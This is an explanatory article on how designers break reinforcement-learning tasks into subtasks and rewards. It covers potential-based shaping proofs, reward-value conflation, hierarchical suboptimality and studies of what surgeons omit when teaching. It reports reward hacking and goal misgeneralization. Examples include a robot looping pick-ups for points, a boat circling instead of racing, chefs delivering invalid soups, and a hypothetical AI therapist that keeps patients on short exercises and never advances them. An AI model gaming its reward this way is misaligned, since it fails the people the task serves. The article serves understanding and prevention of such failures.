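# Who designs the curriculum, and how designer error shapes what an AI learns

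## Breaking a task into steps and rewards: the designer's choices

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and, on a large scale since 2022, the language models behind chatbots. The designer is whoever decides what the system practises on and what earns it a score. For a hard task, the designer usually breaks the task into smaller ones, puts them in order and attaches rewards to the steps.

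Suppose a warehouse robot must pick up a parcel from a shelf and deliver it to a particular door. The robot's *state* at each moment includes its position, the parcel's position, and whether the gripper holds anything. The robot then takes an *action*, such as rolling forward ten centimetres or closing the gripper. The *policy* is the rule it learns in training for choosing actions. After each action, the *reward function* gives the robot a number, say 1 if the parcel has just reached the right door and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends with a delivery or at a time limit.

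Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the *return*, the total reward over an episode. Designers often make later rewards count for a little less, using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a delivery on step 50 is worth about 0.61 and a delivery on step 100 about 0.37, so training favours quick deliveries. With γ at 1, a delivery on the last permitted step is worth as much as an early one.

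The warehouse owner cares about the *task metric*, the share of parcels that arrive undamaged at the right door, and not about the return for its own sake. The designer uses the reward function as a stand-in for that metric, and the robot learns only from the rewards it gives.

The same terms apply to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), defines the state as the user's prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next word or word fragment, and the policy as the model itself. The reward typically comes once, at the end, for instance when a program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem. Most of the other ingredients follow from how such models generate text, but the reward function has to be designed, and the survey counts its design among the most consequential choices in this kind of training.

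### Why success alone is a poor teacher

A *sparse reward*, given only on success, is easy to write down, but an untrained robot acts more or less at random and so almost never delivers a parcel. Suppose a delivery takes 20 correct decisions in a row, each from four options. Random choice gets all 20 right about once in a trillion attempts (4²⁰), and until then every attempt scores zero and the robot has nothing to learn from. If the designer splits the task into four stretches of five decisions, with a reward at the end of each, the robot needs roughly a thousand attempts (4⁵) to get each stretch right, or about four thousand in all, provided it keeps what it has learned.

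Real warehouses are easier than this, since many routes lead to the same door. But the exponential growth is still a problem, and Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in mathematical reasoning, where the probability of finding a correct solution by chance shrinks exponentially as the argument gets longer.

Learning remains difficult after the first success. If the robot takes a long detour and bumps into a shelf before delivering the parcel, it still receives the reward of 1, and training may strengthen the detour along with the grip. Working out which actions deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as episodes get longer.

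Designers can therefore give a *dense reward*, meaning reward at many steps along the way, such as reaching the shelf or getting a firm grip. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. Designers can also start the robot near the end of the job, with the parcel already in its gripper and the door a metre away, and move the starting point back as it improves. Or they can begin with easier jobs, such as carrying light boxes in an empty room. A learner's *curriculum* is the set and order of tasks it trains on before or instead of the target task. Yang and colleagues find versions of all of these in language-model training. One method starts the model close to the end of a worked solution and then moves the start backwards. Another rewards a coding model for each test its program passes, and later only for a fully correct program.

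An intermediate reward encodes the designer's belief about how to do the task, and that belief may be wrong. Accurate step-by-step rewards take expertise to write, and according to the survey, each one gives the policy something new to exploit. Sparse rewards are harder to game because they offer fewer things to exploit. They also leave room for solutions that nobody planned. The survey's example is "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, whose reward did not prescribe how to play. Computer scientists have identified a form of shaping reward that cannot change which policy is best, but designers do not have to use it.

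### From training dogs to training networks

The idea of building a skill by rewarding its beginnings comes from animal psychology. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), traces hand-shaping to a day in 1943 when B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl in a Minneapolis flour mill. The word "shaping" first appeared in print in 1951, in Skinner's *How to Teach Animals*, which explains how to get a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose. The trainer first rewards any movement, then only a turn towards the cupboard, then only a step closer, then only a nose near the handle. If the trainer withholds the reward for too long, the dog may stop doing the previous step and need to be taught it again. Skinner thought that what an animal could learn depended about as much on the trainer's skill as on the animal's own. He also described how a busy mother can accidentally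 teach her child to shout by answering only when it raises its voice.

Machine learning researchers borrowed the idea openly. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) cited Skinner and traced the machine version back at least to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 work on teaching a simple grammar to a neural network, though other researchers had since disputed Elman's conclusions. In one of the paper's experiments, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, beginning with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. It did best on new images when it spent half the permitted training time on the easy shapes. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra examples alone can't explain the gain. These networks learned from labelled pictures rather than rewards, but reinforcement learning researchers took up the same approach.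 Bengio and colleagues conceded that their definition of a curriculum "leaves a lot to be defined by the teacher".

### What the designer decides

The teacher has to decide which subtasks to use, their order, the reward for each, when to move on, and which situations to include.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice of subtasks with Quick Chess, a game for introducing children to chess. The first subgame has a small board and only pawns. The second adds the king and a new objective, keeping the king alive. Later subgames add pieces and squares until the child is playing full chess. For the parcel robot, the subtasks might be gripping, driving, carrying a load and finding the right door.

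A curriculum can branch. Narvekar and colleagues define it as a graph in which an arrow from one set of experience to another means "train on this first", with no loops and with every path ending at the target task. Gripping and driving could each lead to carrying, and carrying to the full delivery. An early task helps only if later training reuses something from it, for example when the network trained on gripping becomes the starting point for the network that learns to carry. The early task also takes time. If the robot spends a week on easy parcels and then masters the full job a day sooner, the curriculum has added six days to the total training time, even though it looks like a success when the week is left out.

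Rewarding each subtask raises the difficulty already described, and the designer also has to decide how large each reward should be relative to the others. For example, the task metric doesn't determine how much a good grip should be worth compared with a delivery.

Bengio and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily when to move on. Developers of language models now watch the pass rate, the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Barber and Denain collected answers for the research institute Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because common training algorithms compare better and worse attempts at the same task. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task at around 70 percent and moving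 on to harder ones. A rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, and the designer can't tell until a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

The designer's last decision is which situations the learner practises in. Researchers call one concrete configuration of a training environment, such as one warehouse layout with one set of parcels, a *level*. The simplest policy for choosing levels is *domain randomization*, which draws them at random from a fixed distribution, but somebody still has to choose the distribution. Small differences in a task can greatly affect how well the learner does. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) reports a test in which AI agents scheduled meetings. They succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the task gave explicit calendar identifiers, and about 40 percent when the same tasks described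 the calendars in ordinary language. A designer who always supplies the identifier removes much of the difficulty, perhaps without noticing.

### Who the designers are

For most of the field's history, researchers designed the curricula themselves. Narvekar and colleagues observed in 2020 that people had made most reinforcement learning curricula by hand, one problem at a time.

With the rise of language models, designing tasks and rewards has become an industry. Barber and Denain describe specialised start-ups, older data-labelling firms that now also sell training environments, in-house teams at AI developers, and software companies that know their own products' quirks. Several of the people they interviewed put the price of a single task at roughly $200 to $2,000. They also cite a September 2025 news report that the AI developer Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on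 environments over the following year. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes a more recent investment in a firm that builds environments for training and testing agents. The firm's backers include insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

Subject-matter experts write many of the tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and prompting skill matter more for this work than machine-learning skill. The bottleneck is apparently managing these experts and checking their work, rather than finding them. A firm may write the task and the grader (the program or model that scores each attempt) while its customer decides how to use them in training. The firm does not always learn what the customer did, so an expert may never find out that their task taught the wrong thing.

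Algorithms and AI models can do some of the design work. In *automatic curriculum generation*, an algorithm chooses or creates training tasks in response to the learner's performance. It may, for example, look for levels with high *regret*, where the current policy falls furthest short of the best possible return. Yang and colleagues describe language models that grade other models' answers, and specialised "teacher" models that give a student model detailed feedback on its attempts. People still choose the algorithm or write the grading model's instructions, so human judgement enters at a different point.

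### Five kinds of error

A designer can make mistakes in any of these decisions. Education researchers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all studied such mistakes, mostly separately and under different names. The five kinds of mistake below are meant to help compare research across these fields. They are not an established classification, and the boundaries between them are not sharp.

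An *omission error* leaves out a step or decision that the task needs. For example, a designer might ask an experienced warehouse worker how to fetch a parcel. The worker says to go to the shelf, take the parcel and carry it to the door, but doesn't think to mention lifting it slightly to test the grip before walking off. The designer therefore builds no subtask for the test lift, and the robot drives away with badly gripped parcels and drops them.

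An *ordering error* occurs when the order of tasks doesn't match how hard they are for the learner. For example, a designer might put gripping first and navigation last because people can easily pick up a box but get lost in a large warehouse. For a robot with a good map, navigation may be easy and gripping hard. The robot then spends its early training on its hardest subtask, with almost no successes to learn from.

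A *grain error* is dividing a task into subtasks that are too large or too small. A subtask is too large when it merges skills that the robot must learn separately, as when "pick up the parcel" covers both rigid boxes and soft bags. If most of the parcels are boxes, the average score looks good even though the robot still can't pick up bags. Subtasks are too small when the designer trains "extend the arm" and "close the gripper" separately, although the robot could have learned one smooth movement. This adds work and possibly an unnecessary pause. Grain errors overlap with omissions, since one could also describe the missing test lift as part of an overlarge "pick up" step.

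A designer makes a *means-as-ends error* by rewarding an intermediate step in a way that makes the step worth pursuing for its own sake. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each pick-up and 5 for a delivery, which ends the episode. Picking up the parcel once and delivering it earns 6. If the robot can put the parcel down and pick it up again every four steps, it can make 50 pick-ups in a 200-step episode, for an undiscounted return of 50. Training then pushes the policy towards repeatedly picking up the parcel at the shelf. The return rises, while the task metric, parcels delivered, falls to zero.

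The remaining kind is the *coverage error*, in which the chosen training tasks are so alike that a wrong goal earns as much reward as the right one. If the right door is next to the lift in every training level, a delivery robot earns the same reward for following "take the parcel to the lift" as for following "take the parcel to the address on the label". In a new building, the robot may then carry its parcels skilfully to the wrong place. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its skill in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

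Skinner may have run into something similar. In 1952 a magazine challenged him to teach a Dalmatian called Agnes to run up a wall, and he did it in 20 minutes. He had taped horizontal stripes to the wall to judge how high she was getting. Half a century later, Peterson looked at the published photographs and concluded that the stripes had probably come to guide Agnes too, and that she could equally be described as jumping at the highest stripe. As far as the published account shows, nobody tested her on a bare wall, so we can't know whether she had learned to run up the wall or to jump at the highest stripe.

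## Proofs about how a wrong breakdown changes the best policy

For a robot in a small simulated world, a mathematician can work out the *best policy* for a reward function, which is the one with the highest expected return, and compare it with what the designer intended. If a step reward changes which policy is best, longer training won't help, because training pushes the robot towards the wrong policy.

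Some of the five kinds of error never show up in this comparison. An ordering error affects whether the learner finds the best policy for the final task, but doesn't change which policy is best. After a coverage error, the intended policy and a wrong one can tie for best on the training levels. The proofs below are mostly about means-as-ends errors and badly chosen subtasks.

### A safe form for step rewards

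The parcel robot can still profit from repeated pick-ups when later rewards count for less. Suppose the designer pays 1 for each pick-up and 10 for a delivery five steps later, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and no time limit. Counting from the first pick-up, a robot that carries the parcel straight to the door earns

1 + 10 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 10.5

A robot that keeps putting the parcel down and picking it up again earns 1 every two steps, for ever:

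1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

The loop is worth nearly five times as much as the delivery.

The designer might respond by raising the reward for delivery, which would have to exceed about 52 before delivering became the best policy. That threshold depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.999, the loop is worth about 500, and a robot that earns 60 for its delivery collects only about 61 in total. The designer would have to redo the calculation after every change.

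Researchers already knew of such failures, including a simulated bicycle that circled its goal, when Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one form of step reward avoids them. The designer first gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ, which expresses how promising the state looks. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

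F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the ordinary task reward. The robot therefore gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting the later ones as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). This is called a telescoping sum. After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and if the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best.

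For the parcel robot, let the potential be 1 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. Picking up the parcel now earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Putting it down earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.99 after one step of discounting. The loop therefore earns 0, however often the robot repeats it. If the robot delivers the parcel instead, it earns 0.99 for the pick-up, loses 0.01 on each of the four carrying steps, and loses 1 when it releases the parcel at the door. With discounting, these also sum to 0, leaving only the delivery reward, worth about 9.5.

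Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against a common misreading of this result. The theorem rules out a net gain over the whole loop, but individual steps can still earn a positive reward, as the pick-up does here.

The potential doesn't have to be accurate, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) emphasises. If the designer gives the highest potential to the wrong door, the robot may waste time there early in training, but it can't gain by staying, since each step spent at a potential of Φ reduces its reward by (1 − γ)Φ. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates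 as starting the Q-values at the potential, so the designer's potential acts as a first guess that experience can overwrite.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy for the worse, unless the designer knows more about the environment. (Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number is harmless too.) Such added rewards can still work in some environments. For example, a pick-up bonus is fine for a robot that can't put the parcel down until it reaches the door.

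Giving a bonus only once removes the endless loop, but as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, it can still change which route the learner prefers. Suppose a direct route delivers the parcel on step 5, and a detour passes a checkpoint on step 5 and delivers on step 10. Without a bonus, the direct route earns 9.5 and the detour 9.0. A single bonus of 1 at the checkpoint raises the detour to about 10.0. The robot still delivers its parcels, but later than it should, and a designer who checks only the delivery rate would miss the error.

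### Practical limits of potential-based shaping

The telescoping sum leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which discounting has little time to shrink when an episode stops early. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the potential must therefore be zero in every final state, including the one in which a time limit ends the attempt. If holding the parcel has a potential of 12, and the designer stops each attempt after ten steps without setting the potential to zero, a robot that picks up the parcel and holds it ends up with 12 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10.9. A robot that delivers it earns only 9.5, so the best policy becomes holding the parcel until time runs out.

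Setting every final potential to zero has a drawback, because shaping then treats good and bad endings alike. *Reward Machines* (2020) shows this in a small office world, where an algorithm computed potentials for a robot that must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Breaking a decoration ended the episode and gave the robot an extra reward of 0.9 or 1.0, depending on whether it already had the coffee. Delivering the coffee still earned more, so the best policy was unchanged, but the shaping encouraged a robot that had never made a delivery to break decorations.

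A potential can also penalise progress. With γ at 0.99, a step that raises the potential from 100 to 101 earns 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01. Müller and Kudenko show that when the current potential Φ is positive, any improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ/γ is penalised. The robot gets the potential back in the long run, but early in training it has only seen the penalty.

Müller and Kudenko also tested how much the starting Q-values matter. Their learner had to cross a 25-by-25 grid, and they gave it the best possible potential, the true value of each square under the best policy. It learned quickly when all the Q-values started at 0, but when they all started at 1, or all at −1, it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. The best policy was the same in all three cases. Adding a suitable constant to the potential can have the same effect as better starting values, but this is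 less reliable when episodes are short or when it matters how they end.

More recent work has looked at potentials that change during training. The 2026 paper on vision-language models, for instance, uses a model that can interpret images to keep improving the potential as the learner practises. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko with the extension, in 2012, to a changing one:

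F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

where k counts the steps. The sum still telescopes, provided that the number used for a state on arrival is the same as the number used on departure one step later.

Modern training programs can break this condition without anyone noticing. Many store old steps in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly. If the program updates the potential of the state the robot arrived in but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the safe form at that moment. But the learner then faces a slightly different reward function after each update, and Bahrpeyma points out that the theorem does not settle how this affects a neural network's learning. Some newer methods keep the best policy unchanged without a potential in the classical form, but they require other assumptions. One corrects the bonus using the learner's own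 value estimates, and its guarantee requires training to settle on a stable policy.

### Rewarding a state for what it leads to

Instead of shaping with potentials, many designers do something simpler and reward the robot for being in a promising state. The *value* of a state is the reward that the learner can expect from then on if it follows the best policy. A robot holding a parcel is in a high-value state, even if holding the parcel earns no reward in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, asked what happens when a reward function confuses a state's value with its reward.

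They write r for the reward that expresses what the person really wants, V* for the value of each state, and r̂ for the reward function that the system actually trains on. The reward function r̂ *conflates* reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k only change the units and the zero point, which make no difference to the best policy here. What matters is β, the degree of conflation. At a β of 0.1, the mixture is 90 percent reward and 10 percent value.

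Their example has three states and judges a policy by its long-run average reward per step, without discounting. The states can be pictured as a robot waiting for an order, fetching the parcel, and delivering it. Waiting earns 0, and each attempt to move on from it succeeds with a small probability ε. Fetching earns −1 because it takes effort, and the robot can then stay there or move on. Delivering earns a large reward M and sends the robot back to waiting.

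With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a robot that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one fetching and one delivering. It gets a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step. The general formula is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). Now suppose the designer sets the reward for fetching to 1 instead of −1 to encourage it.

| Policy | Average intended reward | Average reward in training |
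|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 |
| Always move on | 0.186 | 0.206 |
| Fetch, then stay there | −1 | 1 |

The best policy under the faulty reward is to stay at the fetching stage forever, which is the worst possible policy under the intended reward. The designer's bonus is a twentieth of the reward for delivery, but the robot can collect it at every step, while deliveries come once every 102 steps.

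This faulty reward corresponds to a β of about 0.10. With the same M and ε, a β of 0.05 leaves the best policy unchanged, but a β of 0.07 is enough to make staying the best policy. The damage therefore appears suddenly as the error grows, so a designer could make a small mistake, see no harm, and then cause a collapse by making it slightly larger.

In their Theorem 1, Marklund and colleagues prove a more general statement about this example. If the degree of conflation stays at or above some fixed positive level, however small, the best policy for r̂ earns the minimum average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β². For a β of 0.10, that means an M above 900, although 20 was enough in the table, so the bounds are far from tight.

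The theorem applies only to the three-state example. From it, the researchers draw two conditions under which they expect slight conflation to be disastrous elsewhere:

- Some states offer high reward, but the learner can't visit them often.
- Other states have high value and the learner can visit them often, but they earn well below the average reward.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a thought experiment about an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A patient who is cured stops coming, so the AI can earn its largest reward only once per patient. Early in treatment, the AI may ask the patient to resist an urge for a minute, and it can repeat this exercise indefinitely. If it earns some reward for each short exercise, its best policy may be never to move on to the longer ones that the patient needs. No one has yet proved a general theorem for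 environments of this kind.

By comparison, if the designer uses V* as the potential in potential-based shaping, the robot's total reward is exactly zero for each best action and less than zero for every other action. If the designer instead gives V* as a reward for being in the state, the robot can collect it by standing still. Both designers have the same correct knowledge of which states are promising.

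The problem can also arise without hand-written bonuses. Developers often fit a reward function to people's choices between short clips of behaviour. Suppose a person sees two clips that start from the same place, one in which the robot steps towards the shelf and one in which it steps away. She picks the first because a robot near the shelf will soon have a parcel. The standard method, however, attributes her choice entirely to the rewards inside the clips, so it can fit her choice only by giving the place near the shelf a high reward of its own.

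Marklund and colleagues make this exact under some strong assumptions. They assume that people choose between one-step clips according to the reward in the clip plus the value of the state where it ends, that data is unlimited, and that the comparisons link all the states. The two clips in each comparison start in the same state, so that state's reward cancels and the choice depends only on the difference in value between the end states. The fitted reward function must reproduce that difference for every pair, so it equals V* plus a constant, which means β is 1. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, this makes staying the best policy whenever M is above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the fitted function becomes a mixture of reward and value.

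A similar failure had already occurred in practice. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must cross a ladder to get a key. A system trained on a reward function learned from human feedback stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. The real feedback surely didn't follow the formula, so this example illustrates the theorem but doesn't test it.

### Best at every subtask, worse overall

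A designer can also go wrong without adding bonus rewards for intermediate steps. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, the learner is given a set of subtasks and works out how to do each one and when to use it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents a method called MAXQ, in which a programmer supplies the subtasks. For each one, the programmer specifies when it ends, which actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and how desirable each possible ending is.

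His main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. It must pick up a passenger at one of four places and drop them off at another. Both subtasks use a third, navigation, which the taxi has to learn only once. While navigating, it can only move north, south, east or west, so it wastes no time trying to pick someone up between stops. These restrictions speed up learning, but they may also rule out the best policy. If the parcel robot's subtasks allow no way to test the grip before driving off, training will never produce a test lift. Dietterich calls a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it is the best of those the given subtasks allow.

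MAXQ is designed to find a policy that meets a weaker standard, which Dietterich calls *recursive optimality*. Each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given how the smaller subtasks inside it behave. The overall policy can still be worse than the best one the hierarchy allows. Suppose a robot in a small maze starts in the left-hand room and must reach a goal in the right-hand room. Each move gives a reward of −1. Two doors connect the rooms, and the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The programmer defines two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal", and treats both doors as equally good ways to leave.

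A robot in a room is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper. The fastest way out is the lower door, but the robot then needs six more moves to reach the goal, for a total of eight. Going through the upper door would have taken six in all. The robot's policy for leaving the room is optimal, and so is its policy for reaching the goal from either door, but the whole route is two moves longer than necessary.

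The programmer can fix this by scoring the upper exit at −2 and the lower one at −6, the points the robot actually loses in finishing from each. This is easy in a maze, but in a larger problem the programmer would need to know much of the solution in advance. Dietterich describes an algorithm that starts with guesses and corrects them, but it has to solve the problem repeatedly and may take as long as learning without subtasks. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) mentions another remedy, including the final destination in the subtask. The subtask then becomes "leave the room on the way to the goal", which the robot can't reuse as easily on other trips. Dietterich accepts the weaker kind of optimality because a subtask that ignores its surroundings can be used in many places.

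Dietterich also found that it was easy to define subtasks badly. Suppose the robot can also move west. A programmer might naturally define the right-hand subtask much like the left-hand one, so that it ends when the robot reaches the goal *or* leaves the room. But unless the robot is already close to the goal, the quickest way to finish this subtask is to go back through a door, so the robot moves back and forth between the rooms for ever. Making the goal the only successful ending solves the problem here, though he warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

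The same weakness appears in experiments. In the office world from *Reward Machines*, the hierarchical learner always went to the nearest coffee machine in its coffee subtask, even when another was better placed for the trip to the office. Over 60 runs on a set of four tasks, it improved faster at first than the best non-hierarchical method but settled on a worse policy, so a designer who compared the two early in training would have chosen the hierarchical learner.

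Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, identify a further loss, which comes from making the robot finish each subtask before it chooses another. If a gust of wind pushes a delivery drone off course, a different subtask may become the better choice halfway through. In their small grid example, every step costs 1, and they calculated the expected number of steps under four arrangements:

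| | Trained to finish each subtask | Trained to choose again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Must finish each subtask in use | 12 | 14 |
| May choose again at every step in use | 11 | 8 |

Letting the first policy reconsider a subtask before finishing it saves one step, and retraining the policy with reconsidering allowed saves three more. But a policy trained this way does worst of all when it has to finish every subtask it starts. Liu and Jing prove that, in a hierarchy with only two levels, letting an optimally trained policy reconsider never makes it worse. With more levels, reconsidering can make the policy worse, because a lower subtask may have a different reward from the one above it. During training, sticking to a subtask helps the learner get to places it would rarely reach one random step at a time. Liu and Jing therefore have the policy stick to its subtasks while it collects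 experience, and let it reconsider when the system is in use.

### From the best policy to the trained one

All of these results describe the best policy for a given reward function or hierarchy, which a real learner may never find. For example, a parcel robot with a faulty pick-up bonus might learn early in training to deliver parcels and keep doing so, even though it could earn more reward by staying at the shelf and repeatedly picking a parcel up and putting it down. The designer would conclude that the bonus works, but a later version with a better learning algorithm might exploit the flaw. A well-known theorem about regret-based automatic curricula has a similar limit, since it describes an equilibrium that training may not reach.

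*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) shows how much the details of a training set-up can matter. In its cooking game, two simulated chefs work on opposite sides of a counter and must pass ingredients across it. Only a soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20. The game also has built-in bonuses, including 5 for picking up a cooked soup, whether or not anyone has ordered it. These bonuses don't have the potential form, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. When each bonus went to the chef who performed the action, the trained chefs delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of them invalid and most containing a single onion.

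Urgun and Gungor then tried the same bonuses but split them equally between the two chefs. The average task return was now 65.6, or more than three correct soups per episode, along with about one invalid soup. The faulty bonus for picking up any soup was still there, and the team received the same total bonus for each event, but the chef who passed the onions now got a share. No one could have predicted either result just from knowing that the bonuses lacked a guarantee.

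The proofs also don't show how often designers make these mistakes. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox argues that people often overlook the assumptions behind potential-based shaping. He and his colleagues examined eight papers on self-driving cars that used shaped rewards, and none used a recognised safe method or discussed whether the shaping was safe. The eight reward functions may still have favoured the right policy, since a bonus added without such a method can be harmless. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which experts wrote invalid reward functions, and from case reports such as one about a simulated racing boat that circled for points instead of finishing the race.

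## What experts leave out and misjudge when they explain a skill

When an expert explaining a task forgets a step or misjudges how hard something is, designers who rely on that account can build the error into the subtasks and rewards. Researchers have measured such errors mainly in people who teach other people. Surgical educators have counted the steps surgeons leave out when they explain an operation, and mathematics educators have checked teachers' predictions of which problems are hard against students' results.

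### Steps that surgeons leave out

An open cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which the surgeon cuts an opening in the front of the neck and inserts a tube so that the patient can breathe. In 2010, researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three experts teaching it. They then interviewed the three in detail, recruited three more surgeons for similar interviews, and drew up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) gives the average number of steps that the experts left out while teaching:

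| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Left out, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Action | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

A typical action step is making a vertical cut of about two centimetres. A decision step is a choice between alternatives, with the conditions for choosing each. The list contains only five decisions, so the 73 percent figure comes from about 11 omissions in 15 opportunities. The count for actions is more reliable, but it makes the experts' explanations look more complete than they were, because the experts often named an action without saying how to do it. They explained how for only 13 percent of the 27 actions.

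When the experts described the operation from memory at the start of the interviews, they covered an average of 20 of the 46 steps, or 44 percent. The interviewer's questions raised the average to 31 steps, or 66 percent. A designer who interviewed only one expert, even skilfully, would still have missed about a third of the steps.

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, had used a similar method for colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a flexible camera. They filmed three surgeons, all with a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers, explaining the procedure to trainees who had seen little of it. The researchers told the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. From later interviews with the same three surgeons, they compiled a checklist of 26 steps and another of 16 decisions. (The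 paper gives 14 decisions in places, but its appendix lists 16.)

| | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

One of the steps is to get the camera past the splenic flexure, a sharp bend in the bowel near the spleen. A trainee who hears only that this comes next gets a single instruction that may involve several skills. Sullivan and colleagues point out that naming a step without explaining it assumes the learner can already do it, and that learners are often reluctant to ask. Leaving out the explanation is therefore a grain error as well as an omission. The decisions on the other checklist include how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, which a trainee can't easily learn by watching the screen.

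*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* covers a third operation, an emergency shunt. Four trauma surgeons described it from memory, five with visual aids and surgical instruments, and one, chosen at random, in a structured interview. The surgeons without aids left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps. Having instruments to handle made the descriptions more complete, but the single structured interview produced a more complete and accurate description than the unaided accounts of several surgeons.

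### Where "70 percent" comes from

Writers on training often say that experts leave out 70 percent of what a learner needs, a claim with at least two origins. Jury (2015), in *Using Individual Cognitive Task Analysis to Capture Expert Writing Instruction*, cites both in the same paragraph. According to Jury, a 2004 study by the education researcher David Feldon found that 70 percent of experts were unaware of the strategies they used. Feldon and Richard Clark wrote in 2006 that experts describing a complex task omit up to 70 percent of the critical information. Because the first figure is a share of experts, not of information, seven experts out of ten might be unaware of some strategy and still describe nearly all of the task.

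The shunt study supplied a third version, a share of decision steps. Later writers have also mostly referred to decisions, but their wording varies. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* puts the omissions at about 70 percent of "analytical and critical decisions". In *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2023) write instead that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30 percent of their automated decisions and strategies.

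Seventy percent is a fair summary of what these small studies found about surgeons' decisions, but it doesn't describe everything an expert knows. In the airway and colonoscopy films, the share left out ranged from 39 percent, for the steps that the most thorough colonoscopist failed to mention, to 87 percent, for the airway actions that the experts didn't explain. The phrase "up to 70 percent" is also very hard to contradict. Jury studied how expert English teachers teach essay writing and concluded that the results confirmed the figure, but an omission rate of 20 percent would also have fitted "up to 70 percent".

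All these percentages also depend on the reference list. Sullivan and colleagues found no established standard for colonoscopy, so they relied on their own surgeons. They acknowledge that other experts might have given different results. Only one analyst did the interviews, so nobody checked whether a second person would have found the same steps.

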